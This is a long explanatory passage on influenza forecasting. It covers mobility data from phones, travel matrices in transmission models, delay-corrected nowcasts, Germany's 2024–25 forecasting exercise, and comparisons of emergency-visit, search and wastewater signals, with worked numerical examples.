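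Diagnosed people moved less from two days before the diagnosis until four days after it. The largest drop came on the day after diagnosis, when their phones connected to 1.1 to 1.4 fewer towers than their usual daily number of about three. They also made fewer calls that day. A billing record shows a phone's location only when someone uses the phone, as *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* explains, so a person who makes fewer calls can appear to move less. But this can't easily explain the drop before diagnosis, when the number of calls was still normal.

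The two days before diagnosis are probably the time people spent ill before seeing a doctor. Phone records could therefore show illness about two days before clinic visits do, and earlier still compared with official figures, which take time to appear.

Turning this into an estimate for a whole population is much harder. Suppose 1 percent of residents are ill on the same day and each visits 1.25 fewer places than the usual three. The average for all residents falls from 3.00 to 2.99, or by 0.4 percent. A snowstorm or a school holiday could change the average by far more. In a pandemic, healthy people may also stay at home to avoid infection. The Icelandic researchers could see the effect because they knew who was ill and when, which is the information a proxy signal is meant to provide.

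### How a travel matrix enters a transmission model

For the second use, modellers put travel data in a matrix with a row for each home location and a column for each destination. The entry F(B→A), for example, is the share of city B's residents who spend the day in city A. Each row adds up to 1 because it accounts for all residents of that location.

With two cities, the number of B's residents infected in a day is

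new infections in B = β × S × [F(B→A) × a + F(B→B) × b]

- β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible.
- S is the number of susceptible residents of B.
- a and b are the infectious shares of the people present in A and B that day, visitors included.

Suppose A has a million residents, of whom 5,000 are infectious, and B has 100,000, none of them infectious. Everyone else is susceptible, and β is 0.5. Every day 10,000 people travel in each direction, which is 1 percent of A's residents and 10 percent of B's.

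1. Move the travellers. Of A's 5,000 infectious residents, 50 go to B and 4,950 stay. Both cities still hold as many people as before, so a is 0.495 percent and b is 0.05 percent.
2. Calculate the infections. For B's residents, this gives 0.5 × 100,000 × (0.10 × 0.00495 + 0.90 × 0.0005) = 47. About 25 of them caught the virus in A and 22 caught it at home from visitors.
3. Send everyone home, update the counts and repeat for the next day.

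The table compares this day with a later day when 0.5 percent of each city's residents are infectious and, for simplicity, everyone else is still susceptible.

| Day | City | New infections without travel | New infections with travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection only in A | A | 2,488 | 2,440 |
| | B | 0 | 47 |
| Equal levels in both | A | 2,488 | 2,488 |
| | B | 249 | 249 |

When influenza is spreading in city A but not yet in city B, travel between them determines whether B has an epidemic at all but hardly changes the number of infections in A. Once both cities have the same level of infection, travel between them doesn't change the level in either. Mobility data are therefore usually more useful for predicting where influenza will go next than for estimating how much there is now. A city with an established epidemic also has its own case reports, which already include any infections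 travellers brought in.

The travel data don't need to be very precise, either. Doubling the traffic between the cities would roughly double the first infections in B. If infections grow by 50 percent a week, that brings B's epidemic forward by less than two weeks.

### A mobility map from smartphones

Venkatramanan, Sadilek and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting influenza activity using machine-learned mobility map*, tested how much the choice of travel matrix matters. Their map came from Google users who had turned on Location History, a setting that stores where a phone has been. They used machine learning to divide these records into trips. They then made forecasts with a transmission model much like the two-city example, but with an added stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious.

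The researchers ran the same model with five versions of travel:

- the smartphone map;
- commuting figures from a US census survey for 2009–2013;
- a gravity formula, in which travel increases with the two populations and falls with the square of distance;
- a radiation formula, in which travel also depends on how many people live closer than the destination;
- no travel.

They forecast emergency visits for ILI in New York City's five boroughs, adjusted for the share of laboratory tests positive for influenza. The forecasts covered one to four weeks beyond the latest data (k = 1 to 4). In 2016–17, the smartphone map, the commuting survey and the radiation formula had similar percentage errors, and all three did better than the gravity formula and the model without travel. Before the season took off, however, the model without travel did best. The ranking changed in the seasons before and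 after 2016–17, though the three leading versions still had similar errors.

Phone data was therefore better than no travel data or a crude gravity formula. It was no better than an old survey, probably because the two sources had such similar flows between counties, with a correlation of 0.90. The gravity formula was also at a disadvantage because the researchers deliberately did not fit it to real commuting.

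Travel made little difference across Australia's states in the 2016 season, which Venkatramanan and colleagues attribute to the sparse population. This is consistent with the radiation formula's settings, in which 11 percent of residents commuted out of their home area in the New York model but only 0.4 percent did in the Australian one.

The phone data in this study were averaged over a whole year, so they could describe the links between places but contained no information about the current week. When mobility data are used this way, current information about influenza comes from the case reports of other places, and mobility is not an early signal.

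### Predicting where influenza goes next

The mobility map stood out more when the model had to estimate influenza in places without case data. Venkatramanan and colleagues left out one borough at a time and reconstructed its epidemic from the other four. They also fitted the model to New York City alone and ran it for the surrounding region. For the six neighbouring counties in New Jersey, the simulated start, peak and end of the season were close to the real ones. The model matched the ILI curves for New York State and the wider region less well.

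Travel data have also helped to forecast when an epidemic will begin. *Forecasting the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and colleagues, 2018) linked 35 states in one transmission model and predicted the local start of the season up to six weeks ahead, more accurately than models that treated each state alone. A linked model can use a rise in other states before local cases rise, when a single-state model has little evidence that the season is about to start.

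The same approach did not clearly improve forecasts in Europe. In *Forecasting influenza in Europe using a metapopulation model incorporating cross-border commuting*, Kramer, Pei and Shaman (2020) modelled 12 countries linked by commuting and air travel and tested the model on eight seasons. It seemed slightly better than separate country models at predicting the start of a season three to six weeks ahead, and worse at predicting the peak week, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

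The researchers mainly blame the influenza data. Some countries counted ILI and others a broader category of respiratory infections, and most did not report how many patients their doctors saw in total. Influenza levels in countries such as France and Germany therefore couldn't be compared reliably, and the model needs that comparison to calculate how many infections cross the border. The commuting data was also incomplete, with figures for only 46 to 58 of the 132 routes, depending on the season. The researchers filled in the rest with small random numbers.

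The spread of influenza depends on distance as well as the number of travellers. *Human mobility and the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States*, which used medical claims from eight seasons, found that influenza spread mostly locally. The risk of transmission was inversely proportional to distance to the power of about 2.2, so a city twice as far away had less than a quarter of the risk. *Synchrony, waves, and spatial hierarchies in the spread of influenza* (Viboud, Bjørnstad and colleagues, 2006), which used three decades of data on influenza deaths, found that regional spread followed commuting more closely than distance.

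*Mobility-informed metapopulation models predict the spatio-temporal spread of respiratory epidemics across scales* (Pandey, Zhong and Rennert, 2025) combined these ideas in an "effective distance", which is short between places with a lot of traffic. For commuting data, the paper defines the length of a link as minus the natural logarithm of the share of outgoing commuters who use it. A link that takes 10 percent of commuters has a length of 2.3, and one that takes 1 percent has a length of 4.6. The effective distance between two places is the total length of the shortest route between them.

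For the 2024–25 season, the researchers ranked US states by effective distance from Texas, using air traffic, and compared this with the order in which influenza took off. The rank correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. Among South Carolina's counties in 2022–23, it was 0.51 with commuting data and 0.69 with the radiation formula. County population alone predicted the order about as well, at −0.64 (larger counties tended to come first). The researchers identified the starting place from the same season's data, so someone forecasting in October would have had to guess it.

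Data from other places can help even without travel data, as they did when Yang and colleagues pooled searches across US states. But neighbouring places may be no more useful than the country as a whole. *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?* (Thivierge, Rumack and Townes, 2024) predicted each state's ILI two weeks beyond the latest data, with added indicators of whether ILI was rising, falling or flat in the bordering states. In two of three types of regression, these indicators made the predictions slightly more accurate on average, but the same indicators for the whole country helped about as much. By the time influenza is rising in neighbouring states, it is often rising nationally.

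### Networks for detecting outbreaks

A network can also help detect the start of an outbreak, which is a different task from predicting case numbers. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder developed a method for this called LRTrend in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025). They tested it only on COVID-19, with 12 daily data series from US hospital regions between January 2021 and June 2022. The series included cases, doctor visits, symptom searches and a Facebook survey.

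LRTrend estimates the growth rate of each series over a recent window, such as 21 days, and raises an alarm if growth is unusually high. It can combine evidence from several series in one region. It can also average a region's growth rate with those of three related regions, which reduces noise if all of them are rising together.

The researchers compared several ways of choosing the related regions, measuring the share of real upswings each detected at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Choosing regions whose growth had been similar in the past often raised this share by 10 to 20 percent. Choosing them by mobility, commuting or distance tended to lower it.

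This is compatible with the gains from including travel in transmission models. A town that receives many commuters from a city may follow the city's epidemic a week or two later. A transmission model can use that delay, but averaging the two growth rates obscures it. Regions with similar epidemics may also share a climate, a level of immunity or a response to the disease, even if few people travel between them. It is unknown whether LRTrend would work as well for influenza.

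### Privacy, coverage and lost data

Protecting the privacy of location records removes some of the information a forecaster wants. For the smartphone map, Google counted how many users went from one area to another each week, added random noise to each count and dropped every count below 100. The cutoff matters more than the noise, because it removes routes with few travelers entirely, while the noise typically changed a count by only one or two users. Each user was also counted only once per route per week, so the data don't distinguish a daily commuter from someone who visited for an hour, though the commuter has far more chances to pass on an infection.

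The Icelandic study needed data on individuals, so the phone company and the health agency linked their records using coded identities. The researchers received no names, ages or genders. They could use data from only 25 to 30 percent of the company's customers, partly because they excluded people with more than one subscription. The University of Bristol's *Anonymous cell phone data can quantify behavioral changes for flu-like illnesses* (2021) notes that Iceland is a small, affluent island, so the results may not apply to other countries.

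Phone data can also change even when people's movements don't. *Quantifying the differences in call detail records* gives the example of people switching from text messages to internet apps, which changes what a phone company records. The Google map covers only people who have a smartphone and choose to share its location, so a change in who opts in could look like a change in travel.

The supply of data has shrunk since the COVID-19 pandemic. Google, Facebook and other companies published movement data during the pandemic, and *Public mobility data enables COVID-19 forecasting and management* (Ilin, Annan-Phan and colleagues, 2021) used such data to forecast cases ten days ahead. Apple withdrew its public mobility reports in April 2022, and Google stopped updating its reports that October. For ordinary influenza, forecasters can instead use commuting surveys or the radiation formula, which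 did about as well as phone data in New York. Neither would show a sudden change in travel, such as at the start of a pandemic.

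## Correcting incomplete reports without a proxy

A forecaster may not need data from outside the health system, such as searches, sales and mobility, for a week that already has some official reports. The forecaster can instead scale up the partial count, using past revisions to estimate how much of a first count is usually missing. Many statisticians call the result a nowcast, though it is usually a hindcast because it describes a week that has ended.

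### A table of counts by delay

The method starts from a table of cases by week of illness and reporting delay. In this invented example, a health department publishes figures weekly, and each week's count is complete by its third release. The department has just published its first figure for week 5.

| Week of illness | In the first release | Added one week later | Added two weeks later | Total so far |
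|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 22 | 8 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 23 | 7 | 160 |
| 4 | 150 | 40 | ? | 190 |
| 5 | 180 | ? | ? | 180 |

The last column suggests that influenza has started to fall. To check, the department fills in the missing cells:

1. In weeks 1 to 4, the first releases held 450 cases and the next releases added 100. A first count therefore grows by a factor of 550 ÷ 450 = 1.222 in its second week.
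2. In weeks 1 to 3, the first two releases held 360 cases and the third added 20, a factor of 380 ÷ 360 = 1.056.
3. Together the factors come to 1.222 × 1.056 = 1.290, so a first release holds about 1 ÷ 1.290 = 77.5 percent of the final count.
4. The estimate for week 5 is 180 × 1.290 = 232. Week 4 needs only the second factor, which gives 190 × 1.056 = 201.

So influenza is probably still rising, by about 16 percent in the latest week. Working one delay at a time lets week 4 contribute to the first factor, even though its total isn't final. Beesley and colleagues recommend adding up the counts before dividing, as in steps 1 and 2, because averaging the weekly shares gave less stable results in their simulations.

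The method comes from insurance, where companies have to set aside money for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet.

### Small and unstable shares

In the three complete weeks of the example, the first release contained 80, 75 and 81 percent of the final count. Applying these shares to week 5 gives estimated final counts of 225, 240 and 222. The range is narrow because the first release already includes most of the cases.

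The range widens quickly when the first release holds less. The estimate is the reported count divided by the share, so the same error in the share matters more when the share is small. Chance matters more too. Beesley and colleagues put the variance of the final count at

(1 − share) ÷ share² × count so far

The next table applies this to a week with a final count of 1,000 cases. The last column shows how far off the estimate would be if that week's share were two percentage points higher or lower than usual.

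| Usual share in the first release | Expected first count | Typical error from chance | Error from a two-point change in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 16 | 25 |
| 50% | 500 | 32 | 40 |
| 20% | 200 | 63 | 100 |
| 5% | 50 | 138 | 400 |

The last row resembles the situation for dengue in Puerto Rico. Beesley and colleagues found that simple scaling could be very inaccurate there, especially when dengue was rare, because if each reported case stands for 20, a second report raises the estimate from 20 to 40. The 95 percent ranges of forecasts made from the scaled counts also tended to be too narrow, containing the outcome only about 65 percent of the time. When the researchers instead drew many plausible final counts and ran the forecasting model on each, the ranges contained the outcome nearly 90 percent of the time.

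Using the incomplete counts without correction was worse. Across the dengue data and national US counts of influenza-like illness (ILI), the resulting 95 percent ranges contained the outcome between 2 and 60 percent of the time. Leaving out the latest one to three weeks helped for dengue, but for US ILI it gave similar or larger errors, because those weeks were already mostly complete.

For individual US states, one of the two forecasting models in the study gave better forecasts on average with uncorrected counts than with any correction. State reporting is more erratic, and a correction factor learned from erratic past reports can add more error than it removes.

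### When reporting habits change

The factors are useful only if reports arrive about as fast as they did before. A forecaster can keep up with changes by estimating the factors from just the most recent weeks, but then has less data. Beesley and colleagues found less bias when they estimated the shares from recent weeks than from past seasons.

No single window length is best for every dataset. *Nowcast-It* (Tariq, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a software toolbox that lets users choose the window, and demonstrates it on the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo. For the data of 3 March 2019, a seven-week window did best of the three tried. With data from a week later, three weeks gave the lowest mean squared error and eight weeks the lowest mean absolute error. For the next dataset, eight weeks gave the lowest mean squared error and three weeks the lowest mean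 absolute error.

In August 2019, during the same epidemic, one report included a case whose symptoms had begun 45 weeks earlier, possibly because local officials had reviewed old records. This case caused the method to adjust for many other recent cases being reported very late, which made its estimates too high. Tariq and colleagues suggest removing such outliers.

The second problem has no such remedy. A week later, the number of cases reported in the same week as their first symptoms jumped from 33 to 67. Either the outbreak was growing fast or officials had started reporting faster, and the table of delays looks the same in both cases. Tariq and colleagues suggest replacing the latest counts with a running median, but this would also hide a real surge. A proxy signal could help distinguish the two, because searches or sales don't depend on how quickly officials file reports.

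### When no reports exist yet

Scaling works when some reports for the target week have arrived and delays are fairly regular. Usually no reports have arrived for the current week, and sometimes none have arrived for the week just ended. A forecaster then has nothing to scale and must extrapolate from earlier weeks or use a proxy.

A new surveillance system has a different problem, because nobody knows its delays yet. Beesley and colleagues suggest a formula for this case that joins a proxy with the partial count:

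estimate = w × estimate from the proxy + (1 − w) × reported count

The weight w shrinks towards zero as reports come in. The formula needs past final counts to train the proxy model, but it doesn't need a record of how those counts were revised. Its weakness is that it uses the raw count. Suppose a search model estimates 250 cases for week 5 of the example, when the raw count is 180. With the 56 percent weight that Osthus and colleagues used for a first report, the combined estimate is 0.56 × 250 + 0.44 × 180 = 219, lower than the 232 from scaling alone. Beesley and colleagues did not formally test this option on their data.

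When past revisions are on record, it makes more sense to scale the count first and then combine it with the proxy estimate, weighting each by its accuracy. If the scaled count of 232 has a typical error of 10, the search estimate of 250 has a typical error of 30, and the errors are independent, the search estimate gets a weight of 10² ÷ (10² + 30²) = 0.1. The combined estimate is 234, so the search data hardly change the result. If only a few percent of reports were in and the scaled count had a typical error of 90, the search estimate's weight would be 0.9.

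A forecaster can also use different methods for different weeks. Kandula and colleagues corrected the provisional figures and used search data only for the first week that had no provisional figure.

### The German exercise of 2024–25

Germany's forecasting exercise relied on delay correction throughout a season, in real time. Schienle (2026) describes it in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*. It had four targets:

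- visits to general practitioners for acute respiratory infections;
- hospital admissions for severe acute respiratory infections (SARI);
- confirmed cases of seasonal influenza;
- confirmed cases of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another common winter infection.

Eight models produced nowcasts and forecasts for the first two targets, and the organisers combined the available models into an ensemble. Influenza and RSV had one forecasting model each. The detailed evaluation covers only the first two targets, which include many infections besides influenza, so its results apply to influenza only indirectly.

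All four series change after publication. For SARI, *Development and implementation of a nowcasting method for the syndromic surveillance* compared early figures from the 2024–25 season with the figures five weeks after admission. The median figure was 79.4 percent complete in the first week and 95.1 percent in the second. Some corrections lower the figures, for example when a hospital changes a diagnosis, and the study's method allows for corrections in both directions.

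Wolffram, Bracher and Schienle (2026) had worked out the design for SARI in *Integrating nowcasts into an ensemble of data-driven forecasting models for SARI hospitalizations*, using data from November 2023 to September 2024. New figures came out on Thursdays and covered the week that had ended on Sunday. The design has four steps:

1. Estimate the factors from the previous 15 weeks, as in the invented example but with delays of up to four weeks.
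2. Apply the method to 15 past dates and compare the number of admissions it expected to be still missing with the number that later arrived. The size of these errors sets the width of the range around each new estimate.
3. From these ranges, draw up 39 possible versions of the last four weeks, running from low to high.
4. Run each forecasting model on all 39 versions and pool the results, so that uncertainty about recent weeks carries over into the forecast.

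One central team can do the first three steps for all the forecasting teams, so they don't each have to handle old versions of the data. The method needs about 30 past releases. There weren't enough for separate age groups, so the researchers assumed that all ages had the same delays. The resulting ranges for the two latest weeks were much too narrow.

Wolffram and colleagues called the week that had just ended horizon 0, and they forecast horizons 1 to 4. Since the release came on a Thursday, horizon 1 was the current week, and "four weeks ahead" meant three weeks after the current one.

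To measure how much the correction helped, they ran three forecasting models with four versions of the recent data: corrected, uncorrected, without the latest week, and with the final figures, which were not yet available at the time. Forecasts were generally better with corrected data than with uncorrected data or without the latest week, mostly at short horizons. For the simplest model, leaving out the latest week was slightly better at horizons 3 and 4. Using the final figures improved forecasts little further and made some forecasts from two of the models slightly worse, perhaps because the uncertainty in the corrected data had usefully widened the forecast ranges. Because the first release already included about three quarters of admissions, a proxy for that week would have added very little.

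The real-time results for 2024–25 are stronger evidence, because nobody could adjust a model after seeing the season. Schienle reports that the nowcasts were convincing overall and that the forecast ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should. Most models beat simple benchmarks. When the evaluation included separate age groups, most of the differences from a persistence baseline were statistically significant, whereas few of the differences for the national total had been significant in the 2023–24 test. The ensemble, which had consistently beaten the individual models in the earlier test, was among the best forecasts in 2024–25 but did not consistently beat them.

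### Christmas and other holidays

Some of the German nowcasts were too high in early January 2025, which Schienle attributes to the Christmas break. Holidays are difficult to nowcast because social mixing, decisions to see a doctor and reporting all change together (Gao, Wong and colleagues, 2015, *Comparing Observed with Predicted Weekly Influenza-Like Illness Rates during the Winter Holiday Break*). The Robert Koch Institute (2025), Germany's public health agency, noted that respiratory illness activity fell over the 2024 holidays, as it had in earlier seasons. A low first count in late December can therefore reflect a real fall, late reports or both, and scaling corrects only for late reports.

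A missing release can make an estimate too high. Germany publishes no SARI figures between Christmas and New Year. Suppose 1,000 people enter hospital in the week before Christmas, and the first figure for that week appears one release late. That figure includes about 950 admissions instead of the usual 790. A model that treats it as an ordinary first figure divides by 0.79 and estimates about 1,200 admissions, which is 20 percent too high.

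The break can also distort later estimates. If only half of one holiday week's admissions arrive on time, the average share is too low and the factor too high until that week leaves the window. With equal weekly counts and a usual share of 79 percent, later estimates would be about 2.5 percent too high with a 15-week window and about 14 percent too high with a three-week window. Wolffram and colleagues remove from the table any week that has no first release. This handles missing releases but not slow reporting. Either effect could explain the bias in January, and both may have contributed.

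In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) found that estimates were too low after Easter 2022, and also in Saxony when overloaded hospitals reported late. Estimates were too high in Bremen after the authorities removed records. Forecasters can widen their ranges before a holiday, but they don't know in advance when hospitals will be overloaded.

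### Peaks that came too early

The German forecasts were least accurate around the peak. Many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too soon. For SARI, they predicted the downturn in late January, but it came in mid-February.

Something similar happened in the 2023–24 test. Admissions peaked twice in quick succession, which had not happened in any earlier season in the data. After the first peak, the ensemble predicted a decline and missed the second, higher peak. Delay correction can remove a false downturn caused by missing reports, but it cannot show when a real one will come. The models relied on recent trends and past winters to predict that.

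Past winters are a good guide to which weeks will be higher than others, but not to how high they will be. Wolffram and colleagues scored how well each forecast ranked the weeks of 2023–24 from low to high, where 1 is a perfect ranking. At horizon 4, a benchmark that used only the time of year scored 0.966, ahead of the ensemble at 0.951 and persistence at 0.883. But on the weighted interval score (WIS), which also depends on the size of the errors, the ensemble was significantly better than that benchmark at every horizon.

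The researchers also tried adding data on doctor visits for respiratory infections, which sometimes rise shortly before hospital admissions do. The data made almost no difference to one model and made another clearly worse.

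## Wastewater, symptom searches and emergency visits compared

Adding doctor visits hardly improved the German forecasts of hospital admissions, but adding emergency department visits improved US forecasts by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group. Delphi also tried Google symptom searches and wastewater in the same family of models, and emergency visits helped more than either.

### One model, three signals

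The models predict weekly influenza admissions in each US state. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, describe an autoregressive model with a second signal added. Written out with coefficients, it is roughly:

admissions in week t = a + b₁ × (admissions in week t − 1) + b₂ × (admissions in week t − 2) + c₁ × (signal in week t − 1) + c₂ × (signal in week t − 2)

For later target weeks, the model still uses the two latest values of each series, but with different coefficients. Adding a third or fourth past week made no noticeable difference.

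Emergency visit data can help when the latest admissions figure is incomplete. Suppose a state reports 200 admissions two weeks in a row, but late reports will raise the second figure to 240. A model using admissions alone would show no growth. If the share of emergency visits for influenza rose from 2.0 to 2.4 percent over the same two weeks, a model using both series could predict a rise.

Delphi trained its better models only on weeks from the same time of year, within four weeks either side of the date in question. This greatly improved the forecasts. It also makes the test of a second signal stricter, because the model, unlike the baseline in the Italian supermarket study, already accounts for the season.

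Before the 2024–25 season, Delphi compared the signals by making forecasts for 2023–24 as if that season had not yet happened. It handled each signal's delay differently.

| Signal | Form in the test | Delay in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | Visits with an influenza diagnosis | About seven days, estimated from later releases |
| Google symptom searches | Three groups of symptoms | None |
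| Wastewater | State or regional virus levels | Uncertain, because the processing used some later data |

The test favoured the search data most. It assumed that the latest value was always available, although Delphi's feed of these data had sometimes stopped updating for long periods. Searches still helped less than emergency visits, which makes the result more convincing. Wastewater may also have had an unfair advantage, since later measurements had influenced some of the earlier values.

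Shemetov and Weber name emergency visits as the most useful signal but don't report how much each signal helped, so searches and wastewater may have helped a little or not at all. The ranking also comes from only one test season, and Delphi had little earlier data to train on because it excluded the first two pandemic-era seasons.

### Scores in the 2024–25 season

Delphi later scored its models on 26 weekly forecast dates from November 2024 to May 2025. For influenza, the model that used emergency visits had a weighted interval score (WIS) per resident about 10 percent better than that of the forecasts Delphi had submitted. The submitted forecasts did slightly better when scores were not adjusted for population, which gave large states more influence. Delphi's best models all had an average WIS between 124 and 132.

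This comparison does not isolate the effect of emergency visit data, because the submitted forecasts combined several models and, from 15 January, included the one with emergency visits. That model also had less training data than Delphi's other main influenza model, which was trained on two additional influenza series, one going back to 2000. The emergency visit data were too recent to use with those series. The scores also varied so much between states and weeks that their standard deviation was often larger than their average, so a 10 percent difference could be partly due to chance.

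As the forecast horizon lengthened, the influenza models with an autoregressive part generally lost accuracy more slowly than the others. This is a difference between types of model, so it doesn't show at which horizons emergency visits helped most.

The COVID-19 results give a cleaner comparison because the models with and without emergency visits were otherwise effectively the same. The model with emergency visits performed best, beating the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast on every measure. Averaging the forecasts from the models with and without emergency visits gave slightly worse results. The relative performance of the model with emergency visits was weaker at longer horizons, which suggests that data on these visits mostly helped with near-term forecasts.

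Delphi also ran the emergency-visit model on final data, which no forecaster had at the time. This improved the influenza scores by about another 20 percent. The scores improved while admissions were rising or near their peak, but almost not at all while they were falling. Correcting early figures could therefore have helped the influenza forecasts considerably before and around the peak. For COVID-19, final data made no significant difference.

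### A faster clinical rival

Google Flu Trends usually produced its estimate for a finished week five days before CDC published its figure. Now that CDC releases preliminary hospital admissions data on Wednesday, the lead would be three days. FluSight's forecasts are due that night, when CDC's data for the previous week are already out, so a search-based estimate of that week would no longer have a lead.

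Searches could still help correct the first admissions figure or estimate the current week, but emergency visits could also be used for both. Officials who can see the daily emergency data already have a clinical signal for the current week.

Emergency-visit figures also settled faster than admissions figures. In 2024–25, state admissions figures took an average of 7.9 days to come within 20 percent of their latest value, compared with 4.7 days for emergency visits. Delphi also found that the first emergency-visit figures correlated more strongly with final influenza admissions than the first admissions figures did everywhere except Louisiana. For COVID-19, this was true in most places, with exceptions including Alabama, Massachusetts and South Dakota.

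However, a constant shortfall doesn't lower the correlation and would be easy for a forecaster to correct. Emergency visits are most useful where the errors in admissions reports are erratic.

During the season, Delphi used this relationship to replace some admissions figures with its own estimates, but the replacements made the influenza data worse overall. Only 8 of the 23 replacements it lists were closer to the final figure than the published number was. In Tennessee, the published figure for the week ending 22 March 2025 was about 25 admissions too low, while Delphi's replacement was 122 too high. Emergency visits can therefore improve a fitted model even if they don't reliably correct individual reports.

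Official data can also become unavailable. Delphi prepared a model that could run without recent admissions data, in case hospital reports didn't arrive in time for the 2024–25 season. Hospitals have had to report influenza admissions at least weekly since 1 November 2024, according to Infection Control Today (2025). The article also describes the extra work this creates for hospitals without automated reporting. If the reporting stopped, outside signals would matter much more.

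### How sewage becomes a weekly number

Wastewater data don't depend on anyone seeking care, but turning a sample into a usable signal takes several steps. Burnor, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations between Wastewater Concentrations of Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses*, used samples that California treatment plants took three to seven times a week. Most plants supplied solids that had settled in a tank, and others supplied liquid sewage from which the solids were then separated.

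The laboratory extracted the viral genetic material and used droplet digital PCR to measure the number of gene copies per gram. This method divides a sample into thousands of tiny droplets, copies any target genes in them and counts the droplets that contain the target. When a sample had no detectable virus, the researchers recorded half of the lowest detectable amount.

Many programmes then adjust for the amount of water. If rain doubles the flow through a plant, the same amount of virus gives half the concentration. Multiplying concentration by daily flow corrects for this dilution by giving the total viral load. Burnor and colleagues used unadjusted concentrations, so dilution still affected their values.

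Plants also differ in their usual virus levels, so CDC converts each plant's measurements to a viral activity level:

activity level = exp((ln C − B) ÷ s)

C is the normalised concentration, B is a baseline set at the 10th percentile of past values of ln C, and s is the standard deviation of ln C. Suppose the concentration at two plants rises to four times the baseline concentration. If s is 1 at the first plant and 0.5 at the second, their activity levels are 4 and 16. The same rise gives a higher level at the second plant because its measurements usually vary less. The level for a state or region is the median across its plants.

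In a retrospective test, if B and s come from a period that includes later weeks, those weeks affect the earlier activity levels. Smoothing can cause the same problem, as it did with the South African pharmacy sales.

Coverage is also uneven. In Virginia, 36 plants served about half the population between 2021 and 2023, and 23 of them took only one sample a week. Results sometimes arrived one or two weeks late. When plants join or leave, a regional signal can change even if infections haven't. Sampling and laboratory methods still lack a common standard, and Yadav warns in *Assessing the Concurrence of Pathogen Detection in the National Wastewater Surveillance System* that the growth of CDC's network may have introduced differences caused by methods alone.

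### Influenza in wastewater

Burnor and colleagues tested whether influenza A in wastewater rose before clinical measures did. They used 6,715 samples from 18 treatment plants between July 2022 and March 2024. They also had data on 8,025 influenza admissions in eight counties.

Virus levels in wastewater closely tracked admissions, with a median Kendall correlation of 0.65. For two dates picked at random, the one with more virus in the wastewater also had more admissions about 82 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

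To test whether wastewater led admissions, the researchers shifted the wastewater series by up to 35 days in either direction. They found the shift with the highest correlation, then listed all the shifts with almost as high a correlation. They counted wastewater as leading only if it was ahead of admissions at every shift on the list. By this test, it did not clearly lead admissions in any of the eight counties. In Alameda County, for example, the listed shifts ranged from wastewater 14 days ahead to 12 days behind.

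With ranges this wide, a lead of a few days is still possible, but forecasters have little reason to expect a dependable lead of a week or more. The comparison with positive laboratory tests was more precise because the researchers matched patients' home addresses to the area each plant served. Wastewater led in three areas, tests led in three, and neither clearly led in the other 12. The researchers averaged the test counts over the preceding seven days, which shifts the test series about three days later and should have made a wastewater lead easier to find.

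Wastewater can also contain influenza that doesn't come from people. The California laboratory test detected a gene found in all influenza A viruses, including the H5N1 virus that spread among dairy cattle. From 25 March 2024, some samples contained high levels of H5 virus, probably from discarded milk or dairy-plant waste, so Burnor and colleagues left out the later samples. Without a separate H5 test, a forecasting model could have treated the dairy waste as a surge in human influenza.

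*Wastewater-Based Surveillance of Respiratory Viruses in the SARS-CoV-2 Post-Pandemic Period in Mexico* found no significant association between influenza in wastewater and admissions in the same week, but it found a positive correlation with admissions four to nine weeks later. That lag is much longer than people usually take to become seriously ill with influenza. The paper warns that the correlation may be spurious and does not propose a fixed lead. It also notes that people shed less influenza virus than SARS-CoV-2 in their faeces. This makes influenza harder to track in sewage, so results for COVID-19 may not carry over.

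### EpiFlow: a test on COVID-19

Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *EpiFlow*, describe a method for preparing wastewater data and using them in forecasts. They tested it only on COVID-19 admissions, in Virginia and its five health regions from October 2021 to December 2023. It has four main steps:

1. Calculate a weekly viral activity level for each region. When a week has no measurement, repeat the last one, but leave out any source with more than four missing weeks in a row.
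2. Smooth the series with a Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits a low-degree curve to a few neighbouring weeks and uses the curve's value in place of the measurement. Repeat this whenever a new measurement arrives.
3. Choose how much past data to use. The researchers checked how often the same rank orders recurred in runs of three or four weeks, since recurring orders make a series more predictable. This led to windows of 10 to 16 weeks.
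4. Fit a vector autoregressive model to that window and refit it every week.

The last step resembles Delphi's model, but it predicts both admissions and wastewater levels, using the last two weeks of each. It then uses these predictions to forecast later weeks. Each equation has five coefficients estimated from only 8 to 14 weeks of data, so the model adapts quickly but can also fit noise.

Smoothing matters most for the latest week, but it is also least certain there, because the filter normally uses weeks on both sides and the latest week has none after it. Adiga and colleagues found that smoothing made wastewater levels more predictable. Some of that gain is automatic, because neighbouring smoothed values are calculated from much of the same data.

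Wastewater signals tended to lead admissions by one to two weeks when admissions were surging. At other times the relation weakened, reversed or went in both directions. One reason may be that wastewater reflects everyone who is shedding virus, while admissions include only new patients. Suppose new infections number 50, 100, 200, 100 and 50 in successive weeks, and each person sheds virus for two weeks. New infections peak in the third week, but 300 people are shedding in both the third and fourth weeks. A wastewater signal that is useful during a rise can therefore stay high after new infections have started to fall.

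The researchers compared EpiFlow with two other models. ARIMA used past admissions alone, while ARIMAX also used smoothed wastewater data. The table shows how often each model's 95 percent range contained the outcome four weeks ahead.

| Phase | Forecasts | ARIMA | ARIMAX with wastewater | EpiFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 167 | 43% | 44% | 66% |
| Plateau | 28 | 64% | 32% | 82% |
| Decline | 225 | 56% | 43% | 73% |

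EpiFlow did best in every phase, and its advantage over ARIMA was largest in surges, at 23 percentage points. But its 95 percent ranges were still much too narrow, missing about one outcome in three during surges when they should miss one in 20. The plateau result is based on only 28 forecasts, so the gap there amounts to five of them.

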